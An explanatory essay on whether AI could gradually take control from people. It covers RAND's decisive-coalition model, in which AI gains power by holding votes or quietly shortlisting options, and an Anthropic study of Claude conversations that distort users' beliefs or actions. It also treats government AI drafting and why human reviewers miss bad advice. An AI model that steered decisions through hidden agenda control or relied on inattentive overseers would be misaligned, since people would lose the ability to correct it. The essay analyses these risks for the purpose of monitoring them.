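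This example fits a gradual loss better than the execution of Charles I does, because it involved no revolution. It shows that people can own the most valuable assets of one era and lose their position in the next. But the winners were again human. In the AI case, the entrepreneurs' counterparts would be the founders and investors of AI companies, and the example gives no reason to think they would lose control of what they had built. Duvenaud's modern parallel, that ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in private companies such as Anthropic, has the same limitation. One reply in the debate under Davidson's post was that such barriers would leave more wealth with the humans who were allowed to invest.

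### Labour's share and consumer spending

The economic evidence in "Gradual Disempowerment" consists mainly of two American figures. Labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to argue that the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. Workers earn most of the income, and their spending guides what firms make. The two percentages cannot be added together, because one measures who receives income and the other measures how it is spent.

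Both figures are less steady than they sound. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor described labour's stable share of income as a regularity, but the international database that Kulveit and colleagues cite for it begins only in 1950, so it cannot confirm a full century of stability. Consumer spending was nearer 60% of American GDP in the 1960s.

Employees' pay and benefits, another common measure of what workers receive, make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. It counts different things from the 60% figure, so the gap between the two doesn't show that labour's share has collapsed.

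Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up incomes instead of output, and the two totals are usually close. The larger difference is that the lower figure covers only employees, while the 60% also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. In an economy with a total income of $100, for example, employees might receive $50 and the self-employed $12. If statisticians treat $8 of that $12 as payment for work and the rest as a return on tools and premises, labour's share is 58%, while employee pay is 50%. Any test for a decline should therefore compare employee pay only with earlier figures for employee pay.

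A lasting decline in either measure would matter to the argument, since workers' income is a large part of their leverage, but neither measures who makes decisions. A factory owner who buys robots and directs them herself lowers labour's share without losing any control. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income even if she approves whatever an AI system recommends, so well-paid figureheads could keep labour's share high. Consumer spending could stay near 70% if governments taxed AI profits and gave people the money, even though those people would no longer have any work to withhold.

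Kulveit and colleagues recognise that labour's share is an incomplete measure. They propose also tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour's and capital's, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision, neither of which national accounts record.

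## What models and studies of current AI use show

Official records don't reliably show who is a figurehead. If a chief executive signs whatever an AI system recommends, the minutes will record the decision as hers, just as they would if she had argued over it for a month. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out what happens when she disagrees with the system.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, AI's role in forming policy and in legal processes, and how much cultural content AI produces. EconoTimes pointed out in *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) that they don't specify what level of any indicator should prompt action.

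The word "primarily" is hard to apply. If an AI system compares forty sites for a factory and recommends one, and the directors visit it and agree, two careful researchers could disagree about whether the AI or the directors made the decision. The share of legislation that AI drafts would be easier to count, but ministers have long relied on others to write their bills. A steep rise in either indicator would be a good reason to check whether people could still overrule the AI.

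### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, offer a more exact measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

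Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On a hypothetical board of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to them if AI systems take over some of the seats.

| Board | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only |
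|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, and only their members change. With two AI members, the humans can still win any vote, but only if all three agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can settle a vote without the humans, who can no longer win one by themselves.

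Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose collective control by three routes. The first is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems are given votes. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the company cut its board from five people to three, any two could settle a vote, and there would be three minimal coalitions instead of ten. The third is agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

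An AI system can control the agenda while people still cast every vote. For example, the three members of a committee might all choose option A from a full list of five, A to E. If an AI system shortlisted only D and E, they could discuss the two, vote freely and pick D. Any two members could have chosen E instead, but A could not have won. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

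Applying the three metrics only to the final vote would show a committee under full human control. The metrics would have to cover the choice among all five options, which requires somebody to know what the AI system left out. Human staff also draw up shortlists. A committee that can ask for the full list or add its own option has only delegated some work, but its members lose control if they can no longer do either.

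In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictatorship would have the same structure, so researchers would have to check who belonged to the coalition before concluding that AI had taken control. Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state run by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

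Moon and Boudreaux's model defines a way to measure loss of control but does not show that it is occurring. To monitor for it in practice, Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a single system handles. He and his colleagues are still developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

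### What users of a chatbot hand over

The largest study of actual behaviour, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at private individuals. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

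They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write her comment to a public consultation. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer matches her values, even though she understood the issue.

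A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of harm. Occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as a match, so the exact rates are uncertain.

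Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Conversations that might seriously distort a user's value judgements or actions were rarer still. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an undercount, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

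Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People talked more about sensitive subjects, which explains part of the rise, but the share also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was spread over months. Different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study could not separate these explanations.

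Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This finding weakly supports Oberman's model of an AI adviser, which assumes that more reliant users approve more readily. The ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show whether one person's approval rises as her reliance grows. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, so people do object once they notice the harm.

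Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how much people are expected to like them. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So this part of training did not seem to push Claude towards taking over users' decisions, but it did little to prevent it.

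The study has limited bearing on ministers and executives, partly because it covered consumers. It also counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the loss distorts a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. A figurehead who approved of everything her AI system did would therefore be no cause for concern under this definition or under Duvenaud's standard for an acceptable future.

### Governments using AI to draft and decide

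The best-documented case of an official losing control of decisions made in his name involved ChatGPT, but control passed to other people rather than to ChatGPT. The case concerned the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, books and museums. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits described in detail how the cancellations happened in her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon 2026).

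Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) were looking for National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated grants for links to it. Fox took grants marked as unrelated and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI, and requested a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

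Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, should have had the power to reject the list. On 1 April he objected in an email to Fox, writing that where the stated reason showed no DEI component, the grant should continue, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. He had allowed them to use his name, but nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons.

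For those few weeks McDonald was close to a figurehead. He kept his title and his signature, but his objection changed nothing. ChatGPT had no power over him, though, because Fox chose the question and could have rejected any of its answers. Fox had also searched the grants for words such as "equality" and "immigrants" before he met the agency's leaders, so he and Cavanaugh would probably have cancelled many of them without ChatGPT. The case fits power concentration better than a transfer of control to AI. It also shows how AI could make it easier to concentrate power, since two people with no experience of grant-making could produce reasons for hundreds of decisions without the agency's experts.

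A court could still reverse the result. McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, she ordered every grant reinstated. PBS reported that she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and wrote that using it did not excuse the conduct. She could reach that judgement only because she had ordered the government to produce a fuller record. It had first given the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and after her order it produced about 3,700 more.

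The opinion also describes office-holders who delegated decisions and rarely intervened. According to McMahon, NEH chairs had traditionally accepted more than 90% of the recommendations from the agency's advisory council because they trusted the expert review behind them, but the chairs could still refuse.

AI has also begun to draft rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. The presenter at a staff demonstration suggested that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee took this to mean that staff would mostly proofread. The sample document Gemini produced seemed to lack the text of the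 regulation.

Staff, the department's leaders and White House reviewers could all reject or rewrite such a draft. ProPublica found that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which had not yet been published. ProPublica did not report whether anyone had sent a draft back. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Further losses could leave few people able to replace a bad draft.

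Other agencies have similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and pick out regulations to repeal. But some of the enthusiasm may be for show. One senior technology official in the administration told ProPublica that the Transportation Department's claim to be leading the way was "very much a marketing thing".

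The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to go further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which will use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services. The system will "regularly suggest updates to our legislation", according to the Dubai Media Office. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government later set out principles for the system, which include human oversight and put coherent law ahead of "faster law". A legal commentary on Mondaq describes AI systems writing first drafts and human lawmakers remaining "the sovereign editors".

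Under the plan, UAE lawmakers can refuse anything the system proposes, but none of the descriptions of the plan gives the number of proposals they have rejected. The system may have the most influence before any draft exists, when it suggests which laws need changing, so lawmakers who edited every draft carefully could still be working from an agenda that AI had set.

There is less evidence about elected legislators elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues mention that some British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches. MPs can cut any line they dislike, and politicians used speechwriters long before AI, so this shows little about who is in control.

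### Companies

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, found that where generative AI was in use, workers did less of a task themselves and spent more time supervising the AI. Some customer service staff, for example, moved from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot that did so. The study drew on interviews with managers, workers and technical leaders, mainly at large employers in healthcare, retail, manufacturing and finance. Press coverage of gradual disempowerment cited it in October 2026.

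That matches the direction Kulveit and colleagues predict, but the study does not show that companies were losing control. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools let novices do more, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Employers also made very different choices about how to use AI. Many had blocked ChatGPT on their networks when it first appeared, and the most mature projects often depended on support and feedback from experts close to the work. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of discretion.

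Their freedom to choose counts against the idea that competition already forces companies to hand over decisions. But these were early experiments, and a company could still easily drop an AI tool and go back to its old methods. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to come later, once rivals have reorganised around AI.

The study followed employees' work and did not measure how chief executives or boards make decisions, but one use it describes could affect them. Some companies whose work required advice from several kinds of expert used AI to predict what those experts would say, based on their past writing. A manager could get an answer faster that way, but she might also miss an objection that a colleague would have raised in person, particularly about something new, and have no way of knowing it.

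### Whether human review would help

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of important decisions and limit AI's autonomy in some areas. They expect such rules to be mostly a stopgap. The rules could reduce AI's benefits and would work less well without international coordination, and companies and states might evade them.

A rule of this kind depends on the reviewer noticing bad advice. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi gave two reasons to doubt that reviewers will, in an August 2026 position paper summarised by EconoTimes. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Armstrong and Shah point out that people have long had jobs supervising machines, and that these jobs vary widely in quality. Airline pilots and nuclear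 plant operators have good training and instruments designed to keep them alert. Reviewing AI-written text all day may be much more tedious.

Override rates don't show whether reviewers are catching bad recommendations. Suppose two officials each review 100 recommendations and reject five. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first may have caught all five bad recommendations in her batch, while the second let through at least 15 of the 20 in his. An agency could tell them apart by slipping in recommendations it knows are faulty and counting how many each official catches. Such a test could also show whether reviewers do better with more time, or when they write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux writes down his own view first in his work because he worries that he will otherwise accept whatever the AI gives him.

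At the NEH, McDonald had only a spreadsheet to go on, but he saw that some of the reasons made no sense and said so. A law that merely required a human to review the list would have changed nothing, because he had already reviewed it. He needed the power to enforce his objection. The court had that power and was independent of the people who had used the AI, but it did not rule until 13 months after the cancellations.

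Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as those in democratic government and the military. The committee that never saw option A would meet any such minimum, since all its members were human. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which is more demanding. A transport department would have to keep enough experienced staff to write a rule without Gemini, even in years when they weren't asked to write one.
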